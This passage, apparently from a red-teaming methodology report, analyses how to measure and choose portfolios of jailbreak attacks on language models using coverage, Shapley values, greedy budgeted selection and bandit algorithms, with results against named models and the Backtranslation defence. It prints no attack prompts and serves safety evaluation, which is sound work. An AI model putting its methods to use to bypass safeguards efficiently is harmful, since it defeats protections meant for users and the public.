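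*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson directly tested the assumption that programs fail independently. They ran 27 separately written programs on a million test cases and found far more joint failures than independence would allow. Although the failures were clearly dependent, groups of three programs that decided by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs.

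Here, an attack corresponds to a program and a request to an input. An attacker needs only one success, so the closest software case is a reactor with two shutdown programs, either of which can stop it. Littlewood and colleagues explain that such programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard. The same holds for attacks. In the top row of the table above, the second attack's chance of success drops from 45% to about 23% once the first has failed on a request.

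*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the theory to teams required to work in different ways, such as in different programming languages. Each way of working has its own pattern of difficulty, and the covariance between these patterns replaces the variance. Since a covariance can be negative, the programs could in theory fail together less often than independent ones would, as in the bottom row.

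Choosing attacks from different families makes them more likely to succeed on different requests, but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a model may have had especially thorough safety training on some topics, which would make both role-play and cipher attacks less likely to succeed on requests about those topics.

### Overlap between pairs

Testers who have a success table with one entry per cell can sort the requests for any two attacks into four groups: broken by both, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither. Three common statistics summarise the sizes of these groups:

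- Jaccard overlap = both / (both + only first + only second)
- Disagreement = (only first + only second) / all requests
- Q = (both × neither − only first × only second) / (both × neither + only first × only second)

Low Jaccard overlap and high disagreement suggest that two attacks complement each other. Q, which researchers use to compare classifiers in an ensemble, ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the attacks' successes are independent. The next table shows all three measures for the ten-request example, in which A breaks requests 1 to 6, B breaks 1 to 5, C breaks 5 to 8, and D breaks only 9.

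| Pair | Union coverage | Jaccard overlap | Disagreement | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 0.83 | 10% | 1 |
| A and C | 80% | 0.25 | 60% | −0.33 |
| A and D | 70% | 0 | 70% | −1 |
| B and C | 80% | 0.13 | 70% | −0.71 |

A and C together break more requests than A and D do, even though every statistic makes D look like the better partner for A. The statistics measure how different two attacks are, not how much one adds to the other. For example, an attack that never works has a 60% disagreement with A, the same as C has, and a Jaccard overlap of 0.

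Jaccard overlap also depends on how strong the attacks are. Two independent attacks have an expected overlap of about 0.05 if both have an ASR of 10%, and 0.82 if both have an ASR of 90%. The same attacks can therefore look more complementary on a more robust model just because they succeed less often. Q avoids this problem, but it is −1 whenever two attacks have no successes in common, even if each has broken only one request. Against frontier models, where many attacks rarely succeed, this will often happen by chance.

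A more useful measure is the share of one attack's failures on which the other attack succeeds. A fails on four requests, of which C breaks two, D breaks one and B breaks none. This measure ranks A's partners correctly and is easy to explain, though each pair needs two calculations, one for each attack's failures.

Solver researchers often use rank correlation, which measures whether two algorithms do well and badly on the same instances. In *A case study of algorithm selection for the traveling thief problem*, Wagner, Lindauer and colleagues (2016) calculated it for every pair of 21 algorithms and found clusters that matched the algorithms' history, such as a group that shared one packing method. The same analysis for jailbreaks could show whether attacks in the same taxonomy family tend to succeed and fail on the same prompts. But Wagner and colleagues warn that low correlation doesn't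 prove that combining algorithms is useful, because one algorithm could still beat all the others on every instance.

Pairwise statistics don't determine the coverage of three or more attacks. Suppose there are four requests, and attack X breaks 1 and 2 while attack Y breaks 1 and 3. If attack Z breaks 1 and 4, the three attacks cover all four requests. If Z breaks 2 and 3 instead, they cover only three. In both cases every attack has an ASR of 50% and every pair has one request in common, so all the pairwise statistics are identical. Eckhardt and Lee raised a similar objection to an earlier reliability model that estimated how often many programs fail together from how often pairs do.

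### Marginal contribution

Testers can measure an attack's marginal contribution to a whole portfolio by removing it and seeing how much coverage falls. In the ten-request example, coverage falls by 0 requests for A and B, 2 for C and 1 for D. A is the best single attack, but its marginal contribution is 0 because B or C also succeeds on every request that A breaks.

*Evaluating Component Solver Contributions to Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selectors* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) proposed scoring solvers by how much each one adds to a selector that automatically chooses among them. It studied solvers for SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. In one category of the 2011 SAT competition, the solver Sol ranked 11th of 24, but removing it would have lowered the share of instances the selector solved by 8.1 percentage points.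 In another category, removing the competition's winner would have lowered that share by only 0.4 points.

They also found that the measure's main weakness is undervaluing solvers that can replace one another. Two nearly identical solvers had marginal contributions of 0.0 and 0.2 points, but removing both lowered performance by 4.0 points. Six local-search solvers contributed between −0.4 and 4.9 points each, but 22.5 points as a group. A solver's marginal contribution can be negative because a selector may choose the wrong solver, but an attack's marginal contribution to union coverage can't be, because adding an attack can't undo a success.

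A jailbreak attack with a marginal contribution of zero is redundant given all the others, but it can still be harmful. Suppose the developer in the ten-request example can fully block two attacks. Blocking C and D, which have the highest marginal contributions, cuts coverage from 90% to 60%. Blocking A and B, whose marginal contributions are both zero, cuts it to 50%. Testers should therefore also measure how coverage changes when they remove whole groups of similar attacks, as Xu, Hutter and colleagues did with their solvers.

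### Shapley value

An attack's ASR counts everything it breaks, while its marginal contribution counts only what no other attack breaks. The Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing a joint reward among the people who earned it, lies between the two. Rahwan and Michalak (2013) proposed using it for sets of algorithms, and Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues (2016) applied it to SAT competitions in *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*.

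Imagine assembling a portfolio one attack at a time and crediting each attack with the coverage it adds when it joins. An attack that joins first gets its full ASR, and one that joins last gets its marginal contribution. The Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders:

Shapley(a) = average over orders of [coverage of a and the attacks before it − coverage of the attacks before it].

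Thirty attacks can join in more than 10³² orders, but union coverage allows a shortcut. Consider one request that k attacks break. In any order, whichever of the k joins first gets the whole point for that request. Each is equally likely to be first, so each earns 1/k on average. With k(i) as the number of attacks that break request i, and n as the number of requests,

Shapley(a) = (1/n) × sum over broken requests of y(i,a) / k(i).

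Testers can calculate this in one pass through the success table.

Fréchette and colleagues point out that the Shapley value is the only measure with all four of the following properties, which lead to the same shortcut. The credits must add up to the portfolio's total, so a broken request is worth one point. An attack that never adds anything gets no credit, so attacks that fail on the request get no share. Interchangeable attacks get equal credit, so those that succeed split the point evenly. An attack's credit under the sum of two performance measures must equal the sum of its credits under each, so testers can score requests separately and add up the results.

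In the example, A and B share requests 1 to 4, A, B and C share request 5, and A and C share request 6. Only C covers requests 7 and 8, and only D covers request 9. Dividing the table's request counts by ten gives proportions.

| Attack | Requests broken | Shapley value | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2.83 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 2.33 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 9 | 3 |

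Only the Shapley values add up to the nine requests that the portfolio breaks. C has the same Shapley value as A despite breaking two fewer requests, because fewer other attacks break the ones it does. But a developer can't rely on Shapley values to choose which pair of attacks to block. Blocking A and C, which have the highest values, leaves coverage at 60%, whereas blocking A and B leaves it at 50%.

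The Shapley value can reveal useful algorithms that the other two measures miss. In the 2013 SAT competition's track for industrial and other applied problems, the solver minipure solved the third-fewest instances, and only one of those was unsolved by every other solver. But it had the second-highest Shapley value, because many of the instances it solved were solved by few others. In a 2014 track, the solver with the highest Shapley value had no unique successes at all.

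An algorithm with a low average score can also make the highest marginal contribution to a portfolio. Wagner and colleagues compared 21 algorithms for the travelling thief problem, in which a thief plans a route through a set of cities and decides what to steal along the way. CS2SA had the lowest average score and the lowest Shapley value but the highest marginal contribution. It crashed on 6,284 of the 9,720 instances but did very well on some of the others. The researchers scored a crash as −1, below the 0 they gave to the worst completed solution, so part of the contrast comes from their scoring.

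A jailbreak could have a similar profile if it usually produces garbled text but occasionally gets past safeguards that stop every other attack. Testers would miss it if they discarded attacks with low ASRs before measuring union coverage. MLCommons selected each attack's configurations by success rate. This is a sensible way to find the strongest version of an attack, but it could discard the configurations that would add most to a portfolio.

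*Comprehensive Algorithm Portfolio Evaluation using Item Response Theory* (Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles, 2023) offers another way to find unusual algorithms, using a statistical model from exam scoring. The model estimates each problem's difficulty from the algorithms' results and flags an algorithm as anomalous if it does better on hard problems than on easy ones. An anomalous attack would be worth keeping even if its ASR were low.

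### Copies, comparisons and chance

Near-copies of an attack reduce the credit that each version receives. If testers add an exact copy of C to the example, union coverage stays at 90%, but C's marginal contribution falls from 2 to 0 and its Shapley value falls from 2.83 to 1.58, below B's. The Shapley values of C and its copy add up to 3.17, slightly more than C had alone, so someone could gain a little credit by submitting the same attack under several names.

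Testers can solve this problem by counting each family as one attack that succeeds if any member does. But the scores then depend on how testers group attacks into families, and larger families get more attempts. Reporting scores both with and without this grouping is probably best, since a large difference would show that near-copies affect the results.

An attack's Shapley value also depends on which other attacks are in the portfolio. Without A, B's value rises from 2.33 to 4.5 and C's from 2.83 to 3.5, so their order reverses even though neither attack has changed. Shapley values from different red-team reports are therefore comparable only if the reports used the same attacks and requests.

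Shapley values also depend on what quantity is being divided. In *On the Influence of the Feature Computation Budget on Per-Instance Algorithm Selection*, van der Blom and Vermetten (2026) define complementarity as the gap between the virtual best and the single best algorithm, and they estimate Shapley values for that gap from random subsets of 22 optimisation algorithms. This suited their purpose of building small sets in which choosing well matters, but it would work badly in a red-team report. In the ten-request example, A would get negative credit for joining the other three attacks because it narrows the gap. Dividing up union coverage instead avoids this problem.

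Random variation between runs is the most serious problem in measuring how jailbreaks complement one another. Suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time on half the requests and 10% of the time on the other half, and testers run it twice but list the runs as two different attacks. On average, each run breaks 12.5% of the requests that the other misses. The table would show two attacks that disagree on 25% of requests, each with a marginal contribution of 12.5 points, from random variation alone.

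Covariance is less vulnerable to this. The share of requests that two attacks both break, minus the product of their ASRs, estimates their covariance without systematic error, even from one run each, provided the runs and the judge's mistakes are independent. The same calculation on two runs of a single attack estimates its variance. In the example, both runs succeed on 32.5% of the requests, and subtracting 0.45² gives the correct 12.25 points. Two runs of every attack are therefore enough to roughly compare switching attacks with retrying the same one, though the estimates will be imprecise with only about a hundred requests.

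Testers can also average Shapley values and marginal contributions over several runs. If that isn't practical, they should at least rerun the portfolio on requests that only one attack has broken. D's entire marginal contribution in the example comes from request 9, so it would fall to zero if A broke that request on a second try.

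## Choosing a set of attacks under a limited budget

Most testers have the budget to run only some of the attacks they know about, so they can't fill in a complete success table. Choosing the attacks with the highest ASRs can be redundant, because those attacks may break the same requests. In the ten-request example, a tester who chose two attacks this way would pick A and B, which together break no more requests than A alone.

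### What investors know about covariance

Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, studied how an investor should divide money among securities such as shares and bonds. If w(i) is the share of the money in security i, the expected return of the portfolio is the weighted sum of the securities' expected returns. Its variance, which measures how far the actual return tends to stray from the expected one, is

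V = sum over all i and j of w(i) × w(j) × Cov(i,j),

where Cov(i,i) is the variance of security i. An investor who cared only about expected return would put everything into the security with the highest one. Sensible investors diversify instead, so Markowitz assumed that they also want a low variance. A portfolio is efficient, in this theory, if no other portfolio is better on one of the two measures without being worse on the other.

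With n securities, the sum has n variances and n² − n covariances, so in a large portfolio the covariances matter most. Markowitz's example was a portfolio of sixty railway securities. It is less well diversified than one of the same size spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in the same industry tend to do badly at the same time. For equal holdings, the formula simplifies to

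V = (average variance) / n + (1 − 1/n) × (average covariance).

Suppose every security has a standard deviation of 20%. If the correlation between every pair is 0.5, a portfolio of sixty still has a standard deviation of 14.3%, and adding more cannot bring it below 14.1%. A portfolio of four securities with a correlation of 0.1 between every pair has a standard deviation of 11.4%. Markowitz (1976), in *Markowitz Revisited*, called this limit on diversification the "law of the average covariance".

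Much of this applies to attacks, because their union coverage (the share of prompts on which at least one attack succeeds) also depends on how their successes covary. Sixty variations on one role-play story may add less to a test than four attacks with little in common.

The analogy to an investment portfolio fails because the outcomes combine differently. An investor's return is a weighted sum, so losses on one security cancel gains on another. An attacker needs only one success per request. Failed attempts use up budget but don't cancel that success, and a second success on the same request adds nothing.

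This also changes whether variance is desirable. Suppose a judge scores the helpfulness of responses from 0 to 10, and the attacker needs at least an 8. One attack always gets a 2. Another gets a 10 one time in five and a 0 otherwise, so its average is also 2. The attacker should choose the second, which has an 89% chance of producing a usable response within ten independent attempts, while the first never produces one. An investor following Markowitz's mean-variance rule would choose the first, because it has the same mean and no variance. Markowitz thought the rule more plausible for investing than for speculating, and an attacker who can easily make many attempts is closer to a speculator.

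Spread between attempts at the same request helps the attacker. But the earlier comparison of equal and unequal requests showed that repeating one attack works less well when the spread is between requests, with some easy and others nearly impossible.

### Sharing run time between algorithms

An attacker needs only one attack to succeed, just as someone who runs several algorithms on a problem needs only one to finish. In *An Economics Approach to Hard Computational Problems*, Huberman, Lukose and Hogg (1997) used ideas about risk from economics to combine algorithms into programs that are preferable to any of their components. They tested the method on an NP-complete problem, a type with no known fast general solution.

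Gomes and Selman (1997), in *Algorithm Portfolio Design*, calculated which combination of randomised search methods is best for a given number of processors. One task was to fill a 20-by-20 grid so that each symbol appears exactly once in every row and column. They ran four methods on it 10,000 times each. One method, the fast starter, was the most likely to finish within the first few steps, but another, the slower starter, was more likely to have finished after a longer search. With two processors, the best portfolio was two copies of the slower starter. With five, replacing two of five slower starters with fast starters lowered the expected time but slightly raised the variance. With twenty, the best portfolio was twenty copies of the fast starter, because at least one was likely to finish early.

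*Artificial Intelligence and Operations Research* (Gomes, 2001), a report that includes a later paper by Gomes and Selman, contains a more extreme example from logistics planning. On two processors, a cautious search took about 700 steps on average, and a riskier one took about 4,400. With twenty processors, running the riskier search on all of them worked best.

In both cases, the method that did worse on a small budget did best on a large one. Similarly, in Feng and colleagues' attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to letters overtook the suffix model within 15 attempts. A tester who selects attacks by single-attempt ASR can therefore leave out the one that would do best with a real attacker's budget.

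The riskier search did so badly on two processors because its run times were heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of still running after x steps falls only as a power of x. Very long runs are then common enough that the average can be infinite. About half of the runs found a solution within 500 steps, but about 30% hadn't found one after 10,000.

The remedy is to stop each run early and restart, because the chance that every short run fails falls exponentially with the number of runs. On one grid problem, about 70% of runs had found no solution after 300 backtracks (points where the search undoes an earlier choice). Restarting after every 4 backtracks cut the failure rate to around 0.01%. Seventy-five of these short runs, or 300 backtracks in total, would give that rate if each had about a 12% chance of success.

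With PAIR on Mistral-7B, one three-round run with the best style broke more requests than three one-round runs could have, which suggests that continuing a run was more effective than starting over. In other attacks that hold a conversation or revise a prompt, a bad opening might still waste the rest of the run. Testers can check for this by recording the turn at which each success came.

Gomes and Selman concluded that copies of one algorithm can beat a mixture even when neither algorithm in the mixture is better at every time limit. This supports using the equal-budget baseline, but mixing attacks may still help. Gomes and Selman's portfolios worked on one problem at a time, so all the variation came from the algorithms' random choices. A red team has many requests, and restarting an attack won't help with a request it can't break at all.

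### Covering the most requests

Suppose a tester can run k attacks, and each uses the same share of the budget. The tester then has to choose the k columns of the success table whose attacks together succeed on the most requests. Computer scientists call this the maximum coverage problem.

Coverage has diminishing returns. An attack never adds more requests to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it, because any request that is new to the larger set is also new to the smaller one. In the ten-request example, attack A adds six requests to an empty set, one to B alone, and none to B and C together.

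This property makes a simple greedy rule work well. The tester starts with the attack that breaks the most requests, then keeps adding whichever attack breaks the most of those still unbroken, until the set has k attacks. This set always breaks at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as many requests as the best possible set of k attacks.

The proof tracks the shortfall, which is how many fewer requests the greedy set breaks than the best set of k attacks. At any stage, the attacks in the best set together break enough new requests to make up the shortfall, so at least one of them must make up at least 1/k of it. The greedy choice does at least as well, so each step leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the previous shortfall. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original shortfall remains, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%. The guarantee is stronger for small sets, at 75% of the best set's total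 for two attacks and about 70% for three.

The greedy rule sometimes misses the best set. Suppose that, out of six requests, attack A breaks 1, 2, 4 and 5, attack B breaks 1, 2 and 3, and attack C breaks 4, 5 and 6. A tester who can use only two attacks and follows the rule would choose A first and break five requests in total, although B and C together break all six.

Testers who have a success table for only a few dozen attacks can avoid this by checking every combination. There are 142,506 ways to choose five attacks from thirty, which a computer can check in seconds. *A portfolio-based analysis method for competition results* did something similar for an annual competition between constraint solvers, programs that look for values satisfying a list of conditions. In 2021, the winner alone achieved 49.8% of the performance of all the entrants combined. Its best partner was the solver ranked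 second to last, which raised the figure to 62.0%. Seven solvers were enough to reach 95.6%. In 2019, the same solver won, and its best partner was the one ranked third.

A search over combinations is also needed to find how many attacks can be dropped together without losing coverage, because marginal contributions only measure the effect of removing one at a time. Zhang and colleagues, for example, could have removed any one of eight attacks without losing coverage, but that doesn't establish how many of the eight they could have removed at once.

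Another approach is to choose algorithms that differ from one another. In *PS-AAS*, Kostovska, Cenikj and colleagues (2023) started with 324 variants of one optimisation algorithm, many of them very similar. In one version of their method, they described each variant by its results on 24 types of problem, linked the variants with similar descriptions, and chose a set in which no two were linked. A tester could use this to thin out hundreds of configurations of one attack. But the researchers point out that such a set can include variants that do poorly on almost everything. They therefore looked for diversity on each problem separately and kept the two best performers among the variants chosen. In most of their tests, this did as well as taking the top performers, or slightly better. For jailbreaks, counting newly broken requests is more direct, because it rewards a difference between attacks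 only when it leads to new successes.

### When attacks differ in cost

Some attacks need far more queries than others. Suppose that in the ten-request example each use of A takes 100 queries to the model, C takes 10, and B and D take one each. Under the greedy rule, the tester now divides each attack's number of newly broken requests by its number of queries per request and picks the attack with the highest ratio.

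| Round | A | B | C | D | Choice | Requests broken so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 5 | 0.4 | 1 | B | 5 |
| 2 | 0.01 | – | 0.3 | 1 | D | 6 |
| 3 | 0.01 | – | 0.3 | – | C | 9 |

After three rounds, B, D and C have broken nine requests with at most 12 queries per request. B comes first, although it looked redundant next to A. A is the best single attack, but it is never used because it breaks no requests that the other three miss. A report that gave only ASRs would present A as the main threat, although an attacker limited to 12 queries per request couldn't run A and could still break 90% of the requests with the other three.

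The gap in total queries is even larger. If the tester stops working on a request as soon as an attack breaks it, trying B, D and C in that order takes 55 queries for all ten requests. Trying the attacks in order of ASR takes 1,046 queries and breaks the same nine requests.

The ratio rule can choose a poor set of attacks when the budget is tight. PAIR's best style broke 24% of requests on Mistral-7B with one response each and 69% with up to three. That is 24 points per response for the short run and 23 for the long one, so a tester with three responses per request would choose the short run first and have too few responses left for the long one. Using the remaining two responses on the other two styles would bring coverage to only 48%. Testers can guard against this by comparing the greedy set with the best single attack that fits the budget and keeping whichever covers more.

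The order of attacks matters to anyone who stops at the first success. In *Approximating Min-sum Set Cover*, Feige, Lovász and Tetali (2002) studied how to order sets to minimize the sum of the times at which each item is first covered. They proved that the greedy order's sum is at most four times the minimum. They also showed that guaranteeing any factor below four is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to do it.

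Four is a worst case, and the greedy order may do much better. In the example, the greedy order B, D, C needs 43 queries in total to break the nine breakable requests, and no order needs fewer. D, B, C needs 47, and B, C, D needs 50.

Stopping early leaves blanks in the success table. This doesn't matter to attackers, but it prevents testers from calculating the later attacks' ASRs, marginal contributions or Shapley values. In the example, A's column would be empty. Filling in the whole table would take 1,120 queries. Testers who can't run that many could run every attack on a random sample of requests and use the greedy order on the rest.

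### Attack sets built automatically

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, used the ratio rule to choose attacks on image classifiers. Their method, AutoAE, starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the attack and running time that give the largest gain in coverage per extra step of computation. It stops when nothing adds coverage or the next addition would exceed the step limit.

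AutoAE has both guarantees described above. Its coverage is at least 63% of the best possible for the number of steps that the finished set uses, which may be fewer than the tester's budget allows. With no limit on steps, the expected number needed to fool the classifier is at most four times the minimum. Guaranteeing more than 63% of the best coverage for every problem of this kind is NP-hard.

The team built two sets of attacks from 11 candidates, one for each of two limits on how much an attack may alter a picture. They chose the attacks using 5,000 pictures and one older defended model for each limit. These models ranked only 49th and 14th on the relevant public leaderboards. The sets contained four and three attacks, and the team ran them unchanged on 45 leading defences. The sets did at least as well as AutoAttack and an earlier automatic method on 44 of these defences, and gave a lower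 robust accuracy than any published before on 29.

Most of these improvements were tiny, with accuracy falling by less than 0.1 percentage points on 22 of the 29 defences and by 3.28 points at most. This fits the earlier finding that AutoAttack's best single attack usually lowers accuracy almost as much as taking the worst result for each picture across all its attacks. When attacks overlap that much, choosing a better set can't lower accuracy much further. The stronger argument for AutoAE is that it replaced expert judgement, took about half the computing time of the earlier automatic method, and worked on defences much stronger than the ones used to build it.

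That last result suggests that a tester could fill in a success table for cheaper models, use it to choose a set of attacks, and then run only that set on the expensive target. Choosing attacks by coverage would otherwise require a success table for the target itself, which the tester can't afford.

It is unclear whether this would work as well for jailbreaks. Xu and colleagues found that the best attack changes from model to model, so a set chosen on one model could easily leave out the attack that works best on another. Liu and colleagues also warn that their method may do badly if the candidate attacks are too similar or the model is too weak to separate good sets from bad ones. Many small open models are probably too weak, since configurations of one encoding attack were enough to jailbreak Mistral-7B on every request. It would be better to pilot the attacks on several fairly robust models,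 and testers should choose the attacks using different requests from those used for the final score.

### Choosing attempts instead of attacks

Liu and colleagues fixed their attacks' random choices so that each attack would always give the same result on the same picture. Language models' responses vary, but the greedy rule still works if testers count expected coverage. If attempts are independent, each one adds coverage only where all the earlier ones have failed, so returns still diminish and the 63% guarantee still holds. Testers can then compare a second attempt with one attack directly to a first attempt with another.

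Suppose attack a has a 50% chance of success on half the requests and no chance on the others, while attack b has a 12% chance on every request. All attempts use the same amount of the budget. The table shows how many percentage points of expected coverage each would add.

| Attempt | Gain from a | Gain from b | Choice | Expected coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 12 | a | 25% |
| 2 | 12.5 | 9 | a | 37.5% |
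| 3 | 6.25 | 7.5 | b | 45% |
| 4 | 5.5 | 6.6 | b | 51.6% |

The tester repeats a once and then switches to b because a has fewer requests left to break. Four attempts with a alone would reach only 46.9%, and further attempts could never exceed 50%. If a instead had a 25% chance on every request, its gain would exceed b's at every step, and a tester following the greedy rule would never switch.

This calculation needs estimates of p(i,a), which require several attempts per attack in the pilot. With only one attempt each, every estimate is either 0 or 1, so repeating an attack appears to add nothing. The greedy rule then favours switching attacks even when repeating the best one would work better.

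## How well an attacker can choose without knowing the answer

Even if an attacker can't try every attack on a request and doesn't know in advance which one will work, choosing an attack for each request may succeed more often than always using the best single attack. A selector is a rule for making this choice based on the content of the request, the results of earlier attempts, or both.

### Predicting from the instance

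*SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) describes a selector for solvers of SAT, the logic problem from the competitions discussed earlier. The selector relies on features, which are quick measurements of an instance, such as the number of variables or the progress of a one-second trial search. The team ran seven solvers on thousands of past competition instances, then fitted a model for each solver that predicts the logarithm of its run time from 48 features.

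On a new instance, SATzilla takes three steps:

1. It runs one or two solvers for a few seconds each, in case the instance is easy.
2. It computes the features, or switches to a fixed backup solver if this takes too long.
3. It predicts every solver's run time and runs the one with the shortest prediction.

On a mixture of random, handmade and industrial instances, SATzilla took 159 seconds on average, compared with 389 for the best single solver. Versions of it won three gold medals in the 2007 SAT Competition. Some of the benefit did not come from prediction, because one solver, run as a first step, finished about 43% of the mixed instances within five seconds, before SATzilla had computed any features.

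The usual score for a selector is the share of the gap between the single best and the virtual best that it closes:

share closed = (selector − single best) / (virtual best − single best)

In the ten-request example, where the gap is from 60% to 90%, a selector that picks one attack per request and breaks 75% closes half of the gap. Always using A closes none of it, and a selector that does worse than A has a negative score. According to Kerschke and colleagues, the best selectors for combinatorial problems have closed between 25% and 96% of the gap. Large gains require complementary algorithms and features that are informative and quick to compute.

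Computing features uses up budget. SATzilla's designers capped it at 60 of the 1,200 seconds allowed per instance, and 19% of the industrial instances hit the cap. This can matter more when the only way to learn about a problem is to sample it. In tests of this kind, van der Blom and Vermetten found that the budget used on features accounted for 11% to 28% of the selector's shortfall from the virtual best, depending on the set of problems. Selection still beat the single best algorithm in most scenarios, even when features took a quarter of the budget. It did badly when choosing among 22 algorithms, one of which was already strong on most problems. A jailbreaker can read a request without using any attempts, but needs attempts to find out how a particular model reacts to it.

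### Learning by trial and error

An attacker can also learn from results alone. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Each play reveals something about only one machine, so the gambler has to divide the plays between exploring unfamiliar machines and exploiting the one that has paid best so far. For a jailbreaker, each attack is a machine and each attempt is a play.

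Thompson sampling is a simple way to strike this balance. For each attack, the algorithm keeps a Beta distribution over its possible success rates, with parameters equal to its successes plus one and its failures plus one. Before each request, it draws a random value from every distribution and uses the attack with the highest draw. Suppose one attack has succeeded three times in ten attempts, and another has failed in its only attempt. Both distributions have a mean of one third, but the second is much wider, so the second attack has a 46% chance of getting the higher draw. If the second attack had failed in all of ten attempts, that chance would be about 5%. The algorithm therefore tries new attacks often at first, but rarely uses them once they have failed repeatedly.

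Shukla and colleagues used several bandit algorithms to choose among the 70 attacks in their study of 15 open-weight models. In their main experiment, they trained the algorithm on 9,036 requests, trying one attack on each, and then used it to choose attacks for 1,239 test requests. Trying every attack on every training request would have taken about 630,000 queries per model.

Thompson sampling reached an attack success rate of 49% on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model from 2025. An attack that averaged 73% across the 15 models reached only 6% on this one.

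The improvement came from finding the best attack for the model, not for each request. Thompson sampling does not use the content of a request, and the researchers compared it with the single best attack in hindsight. Matching that attack's performance would have closed none of the gap between the single best and the virtual best, which uses the best attack for each request.

An attacker may not need a bandit algorithm to find that attack. The same 9,036 queries would be enough to try all 70 attacks on 129 requests and keep the most successful one. To show that an unlucky order of requests could mislead this test, Shukla and colleagues searched for an order that would do so. For Llama-3.1-70B, they found one in which the first 129 requests favoured an encoding attack that went on to break only 5% of the test requests, while Thompson sampling broke 67%. If the 129 requests were drawn at random,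 the standard error of an ASR would be at most 4.4 percentage points, so such a weak attack would almost never come first.

The portfolio effect raised average ASR across the models to as much as 97% when the attacker could try five different attacks on each request, chosen according to what the algorithm had learned. This counts a request as a success if any of the five attempts worked (success within k attempts, with k = 5). The models were not very robust to begin with, since they answered 44% of the test requests on average without any attack.

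The team also ran a test without the 60 attacks that had the highest average ASRs. With only the ten weakest left, several algorithms still reached about 50%, compared with about 20% for picking at random. Attacks that are weak on average can evidently work well on particular models, and a bandit algorithm can find them. But an attacker limited to these ten would have done only slightly better than the 44% from asking directly.

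### Whether reading the request helps

Shukla and colleagues also tested three algorithms that use the request's content. These convert the text of each request into 10 to 32 numbers and use them to predict which attack will succeed. In one test, algorithms practised on five subject areas, seeing only one result per request, and then attacked a sixth. The three that used the content averaged 47%, 54% and 70%, while two that ignored it averaged 73% and 85%.

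A request's content may still be useful for choosing an attack. An algorithm that reads the request could learn to ignore it and do as well as the others, so the three that read it evidently learned badly. One possible reason is that the numbers represent the whole attacked text, and the attack's wording may obscure the request. The researchers suspect an interaction between the numbers and the models that make predictions from them.

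*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (October 2026) used the language model GPT-4o as the selector. For each of 100 requests, GPT-4o ranked 30 attacks based on descriptions of the attacks and the target model, and on each attack's success rate on 50 other requests. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2, a commercial model from December 2025, alone and with Backtranslation, a defence that tries to reconstruct the intent behind a prompt.

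| How the attacker orders the attacks | No defence, first try | No defence, five tries | Backtranslation, first try | Backtranslation, five tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By past success rate | 36% | 77% | 12% | 62% |
| By language model, for each request | 39% | 79% | 31% | 67% |
| By Thompson sampling | 43% | 78% | 25% | 62% |
| By language model and results so far | 44% | 80% | 39% | 67% |

Without a defence, the language model's ranking raised first-try success by only 3 points on GPT-5.2 and not at all on the other two models in the study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemma-4-26B. At least one attack worked on 79% of the requests for GPT-5.2, so an oracle would have scored at least 79% if the outcomes were fixed. The ranking therefore closed at most 7% of the gap to the oracle. Thompson sampling gained more without reading the requests, and combining the ranking with the results so far beat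 it by less than a point.

The 19-point gain under Backtranslation is much larger, up to 35% of the gap. But the defence had changed which attacks worked, so the past success rates were a poor guide. Some of the gain may have come from moving a blocked attack out of first place on every request, which requires no insight into individual requests. The instructions to GPT-4o also asked for variety among the top-ranked attacks. A fair test of per-request prediction would compare this ranking with one GPT-4o produced from the same information without seeing the request. Until someone runs that comparison, it is unproven that attackers can predict which attack suits a request.

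In the first row of the table, five attacks in a fixed order broke 77% of the requests on a commercial model, more than twice as many as the first attack alone. Thompson sampling averaged 43% on its first tries, so the best single attack on these requests was probably better than the one with the best past record. Five attacks therefore probably beat the best one by no more than about 34 points. Some of this difference may come from repetition, since the study has no equal-budget baseline.

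### What selection adds to a threat model

Selection makes a large collection of attacks useful to people who don't understand how any of them work. Shukla and colleagues had such an attacker in mind. Their algorithms run in less than 30 seconds, not counting the time to run the target model and the judge, and the judge was an openly available model.

Learning takes many requests, though. When the attacker had no practice set and learned directly on the 1,239 test requests, ASR dropped significantly for every algorithm that saw only one result per request. An attacker who needs answers to only five questions has almost nothing to learn from and would have to rely on what others have learned.

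Published success rates are one source of information for choosing an attack. In the October study, an attacker who tried the attacks on GPT-5.2 in random order succeeded on the first try for 5% of the requests, compared with 36% for an attacker who knew the past success rates. Detailed results for a particular model are therefore useful to attackers as well as to readers of red-team reports.

Attackers can also practise on a similar model. One of Shukla and colleagues' algorithms had an ASR of 87% on the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 after practising on the 12-billion version, only 2 percentage points lower than after practising on the larger model itself. Commercial models may be harder to attack this way. In a small trial, the same algorithm had an ASR of 21% on xAI's Grok after practising on Llama-3.1-8B, and the results varied considerably with the model's settings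 and the time of day. The study covered only single-turn attacks and mostly English requests, so it provides little evidence about how well an attacker could choose among multi-turn attacks.

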